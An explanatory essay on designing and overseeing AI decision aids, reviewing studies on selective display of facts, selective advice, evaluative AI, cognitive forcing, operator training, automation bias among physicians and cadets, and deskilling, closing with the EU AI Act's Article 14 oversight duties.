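Suppose a program shows a nurse a patient's pulse, temperature and lactate, but not blood pressure. A naive nurse assumes the blood pressure is typical of patients with those three readings. A sophisticated nurse reasons that the program would have shown a dangerously low blood pressure, so this patient's probably isn't low.

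Even a true and relevant fact can mislead a naive reader. Suppose a sea view adds 10 to the value of a house, a garage adds 6 and a garden adds 4. One house in ten has a sea view, half have a garage and half have a garden, all independently. Before seeing any facts about a house, the reader estimates the added value at 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. If the house has a garage and a garden but no sea view, the true figure is 10. Telling the reader only that it has no sea view lowers the estimate to 5, which is further from the true figure.

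| What the reader sees | Estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 | 16 |
| No sea view | 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 | 25 |
| A garage | 1 + 6 + 2 = 9 | 1 |
| A garden | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 | 4 |
| A garage and a garden | 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 | 1 |
| All three facts | 0 + 6 + 4 = 10 | 0 |

The reader's first estimate is too low, and learning that there is no sea view lowers it further. Learning about the garage raises it almost to the right figure.

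Over all such houses, the average squared error is 22 if the reader sees nothing. It is 13 if the program always shows whether there is a sea view, or always shows whether there is a garage. If the program instead picks, for each house, the one fact that brings the reader closest to the truth, the average falls to 4.

In this example the program has the exact value, so it could simply display it. Selecting facts to show is worthwhile only if the reader can add information the program lacks, such as damage missing from its data, or needs the facts for a later step.

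### Why designs for sophisticated readers can fail

If readers draw conclusions from what the program chooses to show, its choices can serve as a code for what it leaves out. In an example from Guo and Spiess, the reader has to estimate two numbers, but the program can show only one. The first number is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The program shows the first number if their sum is odd and the second if their sum is even.

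A sophisticated reader who knows this rule always gets both numbers right. For example, if the display shows that the first number is 1, the sum must be odd, so the second number is 0. A naive reader who sees the same display guesses 4.5 for the second number, halfway between 0 and 9. The naive reader's average squared error is 10.25, but it would be 0.25 if the program always showed the second number. Replacing the 9 with larger odd numbers increases the naive reader's error without limit.

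A hospital display that shows only abnormal readings has a weakness similar to that of the rule about odd and even sums. Regular staff may know that a missing lactate result means lactate was normal, but a temporary nurse may think nobody measured it.

Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, because a sophisticated reader, who reasons correctly, does at least as well under any rule for choosing what to show. The best rule for naive readers is also much easier to compute. The problem for sophisticated readers is NP-hard even when the program shows only one yes/no feature, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. A program designed for naive readers can try every set of facts if the sets are small. But there are about 1.9 billion ways to choose ten facts out of 43 for each case, so a practical program adds one fact at a time, choosing whichever most improves the reader's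 estimate.

Designing for naive readers has a cost, because sophisticated readers could sometimes have learned much more from a different rule.

### Ten facts or 43?

Guo and Spiess applied their method to survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. Simulated naive readers estimated each home's price and its other features. Errors in the table are scaled so that a reader who sees no facts has an error of 1, and lower is better.

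| What the simulated reader sees | Error |
|---|---|
| The same ten features for every home | 0.385 |
| The ten most unusual features of each home | 0.460 |
| Ten features chosen for each home to reduce the error | 0.160 |
| All 43 features | 0.236 |
| As many features as reduce the error (median 25) | 0.132 |

Ten well-chosen features gave better results than all 43. Overload did not cause the difference, because no people took part and the simulated reader was a formula that could combine any number of features.

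The method also had an advantage that a real program would lack, because it had the home's true price, as reported by the owner. It scored each possible fact by how close it would bring the reader to that price. A reader who sees all 43 features knows them exactly, so that reader's only remaining error is in the price. Showing ten features can do better only by steering the reader closer to the true price than the 43 features justify, which the program could do because it had the price.

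A program valuing a home for sale doesn't have the sale price, so it would have to choose features that bring the reader close to its own prediction instead. Showing all 43 features would bring the simulated reader to exactly that prediction, so no selection of ten could do better. Only one of the rules that adapted to each home worked without the price. It picked the most unusual features, and it did worse than the best fixed list of the same length. That rule is crude because it ignores how features relate to one another. A better one might beat a fixed list, but the simulation doesn't show by how much.

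The stronger reason to show real operators ten facts instead of 43 is that they have limited time and attention, which the simulation left out. An experiment could test this by giving some valuers all 43 facts, others the same ten facts for every home, and others ten facts chosen for each home without using its price.

### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a program that decides when to give advice. They asked 1,096 online participants to estimate the risk that each of 50 criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. An algorithm also estimated each risk. After a participant's first answer, the program predicted whether the algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's, and showed it only if so. The researchers had trained the program on 6,250 estimates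 by earlier participants.

They scored each final estimate as 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random times | 0.755 |
| Always, after answering | 0.770 |
| When the program predicted it would help | 0.781 |
| Exactly when it was more accurate than their own | 0.825 |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Selective advice beat constant advice by only 0.011, compared with a gain of 0.051 from giving constant advice instead of none. The last row is an upper limit, because a real program can't identify the more accurate estimate in advance.

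The program was right about whether to give advice 74% of the time. Given how often it gave advice, this implies that about a third of its advice was no more accurate than the participant's own answer. It also gave no advice in about a third of the cases where the algorithm was more accurate.

Participants responded more strongly to rare advice, which Noti and Chen call a "scarcity effect". Among those who saw advice at random times, people who happened to see it less often moved their answers further towards it. This helps when the advice is right, but it also gives wrong advice more influence.

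With selective advice, people also raised fewer false alarms but missed more violations. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, participants with selective advice wrongly rated 23% of defendants who kept to the terms as high risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. They wrongly rated 51% of those who broke them as low risk, compared with 42% under constant advice. A hospital using selective advice would have to set a lower threshold for treatment to avoid missing more infections.

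On a ward, the nurse would have to spend time estimating every patient's risk before the program could determine whether to show an alert. A sophisticated nurse might also take the lack of an alert as confirmation of the estimate, when the program had only failed to detect a mistake.

A program can also aim its recommendations at cases where people are likely to be unsure, without asking them for an answer each time. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, compared several recommendation algorithms in an online experiment with 25 hypothetical hiring decisions per person. The most successful one was designed on the assumption that recommendations would change people's decisions only when those people were uncertain. People using it did better than both unaided people and the best algorithm alone. Designers of such a system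 need data on which applicants turn out to be good and on where people make mistakes.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller proposed a different approach, called evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The aid may narrow down the possible answers, but it doesn't have to recommend one. The operator chooses which answer to examine, and the aid gives evidence for and against it. A doctor might ask for the evidence for and against pneumonia, then do the same for heart failure.

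The aid needs a measure of how strongly each fact supports each answer. One such measure is the weight of evidence:

weight = log [ P(fact | answer is right) / P(fact | answer is wrong) ]

If 60% of expensive houses are new but only 20% of others are, being new has a weight of log 3 in favour of a high price. A positive weight supports the answer and a negative weight counts against it. Adding the weights of several facts about a house gives their total support for a high price, but this counts some evidence twice unless the facts are independent once we know whether the house is expensive.

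*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) used this measure in experiments where people judged from six features whether a house's price was low, medium or high. Participants who saw the evidence for all three answers without a recommendation were more accurate than those who saw a recommendation with its evidence. They agreed with fewer of the program's wrong predictions, but also rejected slightly more of its right ones.

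Kornowicz (2024) found no such benefit in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. He gave 375 people 20 personal characteristics of each of four people and asked them to estimate the chance that each earned more than the median income. The average squared error was 0.230 for participants who could click to see evidence for and against, 0.200 for those without AI and 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation. These differences could be due to chance. Participants who could click to see evidence also took about ten seconds longer per estimate than those without AI, and only 57 of the 91 opened it every time.

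Twenty characteristics produce a longer list of evidence than six, which may explain why the approach did worse in Kornowicz's experiment. If so, the approach would be poorly suited to a patient with 200 variables unless the aid also selected which evidence to show. But the experiments differed in other ways, including payment, the number of tasks and whether people had to click to see the evidence.

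Recommendations can also affect how much evidence people want before they say yes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people solve puzzles by judging whether a particular theme connected some of 16 words. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Participants were about equally accurate with a recommendation, with evidence alone and with no AI.

To separate accuracy from willingness to say yes, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory. If H is the share of real themes that people accept and F is the share of false themes that they accept, their threshold is

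c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. c is positive when people tend to say no and negative when they tend to say yes. For example, suppose there are equal numbers of real and false themes. If people accept 70% of the real themes and 30% of the false ones, c is 0 and they are right 70% of the time. If they accept 80% and 42%, c is about −0.3, but they are still right 69% of the time.

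The baseline threshold for saying yes in the experiment was 1.16. Recommendations lowered it by 0.19 on their own and by 0.34 with explanations. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which could be due to chance. Participants given recommendations still tended to say no, so the change may have made them less biased, although Benk and Miller call it a hidden bias. Whether a lower threshold is harmful depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It could lead police to accuse more innocent people, but could also help nurses miss fewer infections.

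The clearest drawback of showing evidence alone was that participants took longer, an average of 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation. The same difference would add more than an hour a day for a fraud analyst who judges 200 payments daily.

### Making operators think first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people so that they think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms of it with 199 online participants. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, found the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

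| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, participants with forcing still did much worse than people without AI. Forcing also did not significantly improve accuracy over all meals. The figures imply that when the AI was right, participants found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. At these rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 80% of the time. This threshold is a rough estimate from a small difference, but it shows why a hospital with an accurate aid might not want to use forcing for every alert.

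Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Staff who find a design irritating may try to bypass it, for example by entering an arbitrary answer to make the recommendation appear.

Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that forcing helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. This was true of the whole task, which included choosing a good replacement. But when the AI was wrong, forcing increased how often people found the right ingredient by about the same amount, from 8% to 29% for people high in this trait and from 9% to 26% for people low in it.

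Later results have been less encouraging. Answering first did not improve physicians' performance in the heart-sound trial. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in a test with 373 participants, three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who answered first were less likely to use an AI's advice, even though it was more accurate than they were. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models, cites some research in which forcing worsened automation bias. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

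Forcing makes people use what they already know but gives them no new evidence. Participants in the meal experiment could see the food and were right about half the time on the meals the AI got wrong, so they had useful knowledge that they were setting aside when they saw the AI's suggestion. A nurse who has never met the patient and can't review the chart has little to base a first answer on.

Recording an operator's first answer can still be useful. If nurses gave their own answer before seeing each alert in a small random sample, the hospital could measure how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

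### Who decides what to leave out?

Whoever selects the facts can mislead the operator without showing anything false. In the earlier example, a house with a sea view but no garage or garden has an added value of 10. A seller's program could show a naive buyer only the sea view, which would raise the buyer's estimate to 15. A rival bidder's program could show the seller's agent only that there is no garage, which would lower a naive agent's estimate to 3.

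Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a designer with different aims could deceive people in this way. They argue that selecting facts leaves less room for deception than summarizing them, because selection can't change the facts. This is an advantage only if the operator can look up the facts that were left out.

The other designs also give their suppliers power over the operator. The supplier of a selective adviser decides when it gives no advice, and the supplier of an evaluative aid decides how much weight each fact gets. Even a supplier with good intentions may choose facts that make its system look reliable. For example, a program that selects the readings that best support its alerts will tend to omit those that would make a nurse doubt them.

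Publishing the rule that selects what the display shows would help experienced operators notice what is missing, but it wouldn't help those who trust the display without question. Letting staff open the full record protects them only when they suspect a problem and have time to look. A hospital could also have a second clinician review the full record for a random sample of decisions. If these reviews often led to a different decision because of a fact the display left out, the hospital would know the rule needed to change.

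## What can training change?

Training can teach operators some of the patterns an AI system has learned, teach them when the system tends to fail, or maintain their own skill at the task. For example, a nurse who has learned some of the patterns a sepsis detection system uses can recognise more cases herself. If she knows which patients the system tends to get wrong, she can check its alerts for them more closely. If she can still recognise sepsis unaided, she can manage when the system misses a case or stops working.

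Small experiments suggest that people can learn from AI systems. Teaching people that these systems make mistakes seems to make them check the output more, but doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when an AI gave them wrong advice. Some evidence suggests that routine use of AI reduces doctors' unaided performance, though the main study can't establish the cause.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

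One ambitious attempt to teach people what an AI system has learned was in chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in its play that strong human players did not already use, and tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

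AlphaZero has a neural network, which turns each position into thousands of numbers, and a search, which explores possible continuations. The researchers assumed that an idea, or concept, corresponds to a weighted combination of the network's numbers. To find one, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with others that it had explored and rated as worse. They then looked for a set of weights, v, that gave the preferred continuation at least as high a score at every step t:

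v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺ stands for the network's numbers in the preferred continuation and z⁻ for its numbers in the worse one. The researchers favoured weights that were mostly zero, so that each concept would depend on only a few of the numbers.

Suppose the network used just three numbers: 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 after the preferred move, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 after a worse one. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 give the two moves scores of 0.9 and 0.3. The first number may therefore represent something that AlphaZero's play tends to increase, such as space for its pieces. The method finds the weights but does not describe the idea behind them.

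Many of the concepts found in AlphaZero are already familiar or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. One was to test whether a concept could be taught. They collected positions that fitted the concept and took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version's best move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this early version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

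To test for novelty, they recorded the network's numbers for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Of 1,000 concepts, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. Passing shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but someone may already have thought of it.

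Each grandmaster then solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers did not name or explain the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
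| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. The pushed pawn leaves Black's king weaker, and in one continuation this makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses the game. A player who copied the sacrifice but not the preparation would have done better to ignore AlphaZero. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

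### How much did the grandmasters learn?

The results are encouraging, but they come from only four players and 13 concepts. The players improved on eight concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But given how many concepts the players improved and got worse on, the standard error must be at least 0.32, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero, not seven. The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

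After seeing several of AlphaZero's answers, the grandmasters may simply have started to look for stranger moves, a more general lesson than the concepts themselves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely among top players, who already look for such moves routinely.

The researchers could have tested for this by having a second group of grandmasters study AlphaZero's moves from unrelated positions. They ran a similar test on their AI student by training a comparison student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less.

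On the other hand, the scores may understate what the players understood. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues note that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the new puzzles but then chose a different one. The players seemed not to learn one concept at all, which involved giving up material to gain space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a similar puzzle afterwards.

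The players included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, so their results are weak evidence of how well ordinary professionals would learn. The experiment also did not test whether the players remembered the concepts later or won more games. Still, it suggests that experts can learn ideas from examples even if nobody can put those ideas into words.

### Tips and contrastive explanations

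Simpler lessons may be enough for most workers. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Park Sinchaisri developed an algorithm that compares people's decisions with the best available strategy and turns the difference that hurts performance most into a one-line tip. In their experiments, participants managed a virtual kitchen by assigning tasks to its workers. Participants who received the algorithm's tips did better than those who received tips from simpler methods. They also combined the tips with their own experience and found good strategies that the tips did not mention.

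The two-step sepsis plan of less fluid followed by a drug is worth only 0.42 if staff follow the first step 90% of the time and the second 40%. The hospital could give them a tip: "If you gave the smaller volume, start the drug after an hour without waiting to see whether the fluid works." If the tip raised the rate for the second step to 90%, the plan would be worth 0.87.

Explanations can also teach, if they address the mistake a person is likely to make. A contrastive explanation compares the AI's choice with the choice a person would probably have made. An ordinary explanation might list high lactate as a factor in an alert. A contrastive one might add that the nurse probably thinks the patient is stable because his blood pressure is normal, but that lactate can rise before blood pressure falls.

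Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested contrastive explanations with 628 people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025). People who had seen these explanations later made better decisions on their own than people who had seen ordinary ones. Their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate.

These results are more relevant to ordinary work than the chess study, but both methods work only if the lesson is short. A tip can correct one common mistake or prepare staff for the next step of a plan, but it can't teach a nurse to estimate a risk that depends on small contributions from 200 variables. Operators who learn a few of a system's patterns will still have to take much of its advice on trust.

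### Showing trainees the system's errors

Trainees can also practise with a system that makes mistakes. In a 2008 study by Bahner and colleagues, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more of the available information before accepting its diagnoses. The simulation gave them the information they needed for the check, but a nurse with two minutes may not have it.

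More checking is useful only if it helps people tell right advice from wrong. If training merely makes nurses more suspicious of an accurate system, they may catch more of its errors but reject even more of its right answers.

Training about a particular weakness should avoid some of this harm. If the nurses learn that the system often misjudges transplant patients, they can check those patients more carefully and treat other alerts as before. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues that suggests such training can help. A brief lesson on how a model's performance can differ between kinds of data reduced people's over-reliance on the model in cases unlike its training data.

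A hospital can teach staff about a weakness in a decision aid only if someone has found it. Staff also have to recognise the cases it affects, which is easy if the weakness concerns transplant patients but harder if it depends on a combination of readings.

### People who misjudge their own ability

People need some idea of how good they are at a task to decide whether to follow advice about it. In a study by He and colleagues, 249 people answered logical reasoning questions with an AI's help. Those who overestimated their performance relied on the AI less than others did, which made their results worse.

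Some participants took a tutorial that showed them the correct answers after they had answered questions and, when they were wrong, explained why the correct answer was right and theirs was not. The tutorial made people's estimates of their own performance much more accurate. People who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, but people who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately and did worse. Across all participants, the tutorial did not significantly improve reliance or performance.

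Teaching people that they are more accurate than they thought can lead to worse decisions if the AI is still more accurate than they are. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time. Someone who is right 60% of the time but believes they are right only 40% of the time will tend to follow the AI, which is usually the better choice. If the tutorial corrects this belief, they may overrule the AI more often. He and colleagues similarly suggest that the tutorial may have given these participants an illusion of being superior to the AI.

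A tutorial has to show people how their performance compares with the system's, preferably for each kind of case. A nurse who learns that her judgment is correct for 80% of patients still doesn't know when to overrule a system that is correct for 90%. If she learns that she does better than the system with transplant patients and worse with everyone else, she knows to overrule it only for transplant patients.

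### Trained doctors and wrong advice

The best-known test of AI training with professionals took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

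The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and use their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

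| | No errors in the advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice gave the correct diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where their advice contained errors, compared with 90.5% for the other group. The errors would then have lowered their accuracy by almost 29 percentage points in those cases.

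The trial shows that a 20-hour course does not prevent over-reliance. It can't show how much, if at all, the course reduces over-reliance, because every participant had taken it. An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also trained all 60 of its participants beforehand, so it can't show this either. To measure the effect, a trial would have to give the course to only some physicians, chosen at random, and then give everyone the same flawed advice.

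A later trial suggests that physicians already trained in AI can still benefit from cues about how reliable its recommendations are. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a rating averaged from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

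Physicians can learn from a course that some advice will be wrong, but the traffic light suggested which advice to doubt. Its benefit may be smaller in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, which gave other language models a good chance of spotting them. If those models make the same errors that ChatGPT makes on its own, the light could be green for wrong advice.

### West Point cadets and the public

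Results seem better at the US Military Academy at West Point, which teaches all its cadets about AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, including the United States. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. These rates are adjusted for age, sex, trust in AI, AI background and accuracy in practice rounds.

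The difference is large, but training is only one possible reason for it. West Point selects its students, and the cadets may have been more careful or more motivated before they arrived. They may also have taken the task more seriously because they expect to make such decisions in their careers. Most of the public group lived outside the United States. The group also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, who had had many more chances to use AI tools and see them fail.

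The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy, but five rounds are a rough measure of ability. A person with a true accuracy of 75% would get three or fewer of five rounds right more than a third of the time.

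After allowing for the difference between the groups, the analysis showed no sign that people who knew more about AI followed wrong advice less often. This counts against the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot definitively prove that training was the cause. West Point could test this by teaching a random half of a class about AI before the aircraft task and the other half afterwards.

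Training might teach people to consider how well an adviser has been tested, which cadets seemed to do already. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The public's rates were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%). Paying attention to these descriptions couldn't improve anyone's score in this experiment, because they had no bearing on whether the advice was right, but it would be a useful habit with real systems.

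Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept right advice. The figures don't support this well. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials with AI advice should have had right advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of these as rejections. But cadets who are right 77% of the time would already agree with most right advice, so the count seems to include many trials in which cadets kept an answer that the AI had confirmed.

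### Does routine use of AI reduce skill?

An operator who is worse at a task without AI is also less able to notice when the system is wrong. The main evidence that routine use of AI can weaken people's unaided performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

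van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, describes a study of doctors who had used such a system routinely. Before its introduction, they found at least one adenoma in 28% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22% of the colonoscopies that they did without AI. Van Zyl calls this a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy, but it is a fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth, in how often doctors found an adenoma.

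The study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), compared 795 colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. A difference of this size is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the researchers did not assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier.

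Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to waiting for the system's marks and searched less actively without them. If so, a reminder or a few unaided sessions might restore their performance quickly, whereas lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Repeating the study with a comparison group of doctors who never used AI would help rule out other changes over time as the cause.

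Whether the fall matters to patients also depends on how often the doctors have AI. Suppose AI raises detection by four percentage points when it is on but lowers unaided detection by six. Patients as a whole benefit if more than 60% of colonoscopies use AI. A hospital that has it in only one room could find fewer adenomas than before.

The other evidence that van Zyl cites is weaker. In a survey of 666 people, those who used AI tools more often did worse on measures of critical thinking, but people who find such thinking difficult may be more likely to use AI. In an experiment at the MIT Media Lab, people who had written essays with a language model wrote worse when they lost access to it. They had also shown weaker connections in brain activity than people who wrote unaided. Van Zyl concludes that AI use produces lasting changes in how well people can think. A simpler reading is that people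 put in less effort and get less practice when a program does part of the work.

Van Zyl also warns that trainees who rely on AI from the start may never acquire the skills their seniors have. This could matter more than any loss of skill among experienced staff. The senior radiology residents who resisted wrong risk estimates had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. Knowledge of the task probably protects people from wrong advice better than knowledge of AI does, although no experiment has assigned people to spend years learning one or the other. Trainees who spend their rotation agreeing with a program may not have that protection when they become seniors.

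Hospitals can keep doctors in practice without withholding AI from patients. For example, a radiologist can read a mammogram and record an opinion before seeing the AI's marks. In the heart-sound trial, answering first did not help physicians with the case at hand, but it may still maintain their skill over several years, which can't be measured in a single session. Recording an opinion first would take extra time with every image, so a hospital might require it only for trainees or for a sample of cases.

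### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

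These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it would not have covered Maven.

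| What overseers must be able to do | What the evidence on training suggests |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice malfunctions | A brief lesson reduced over-reliance on unfamiliar data |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse with wrong advice |
| Interpret the output correctly | Contrastive explanations improved people's own decisions, which is a related skill |
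| Override the output | Cadets followed less wrong advice than the public, but training may not be the reason |
| Stop the system | Doctors may do worse unaided after using AI routinely |

The requirement about automation bias is the easiest for training to meet, because the Act asks only that overseers remain aware of the bias, and an hour's lecture could achieve that. But the physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate a language model's output critically, and they still did worse when the output was wrong. An organisation could therefore comply with this part of Article 14 without reducing the number of wrong recommendations its staff accept.

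The requirement to notice malfunctions is much harder to meet. Few physicians in the heart-sound trial mentioned without prompting that their aid had got worse, even though it ended up always wrong. One person would hardly notice a smaller fall in accuracy, from 90% to 80%. An overseer who sees 20 cases a week would see only about two more errors a week, even if they recognised every one. Detecting such a fall is therefore mainly a job for the organisation.

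Article 14 requires that overseers be enabled to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate", which allows a realistic division of work. A bank could make its analysts responsible for detecting a gradual decline in a credit-scoring system. It could train loan officers to correct false entries, recognise the kinds of applicant the system scores inaccurately, and decide a case without the score. Before letting loan officers oversee real decisions, it could test whether they can find the wrong scores in a set of past applications, instead of relying on a certificate of attendance.
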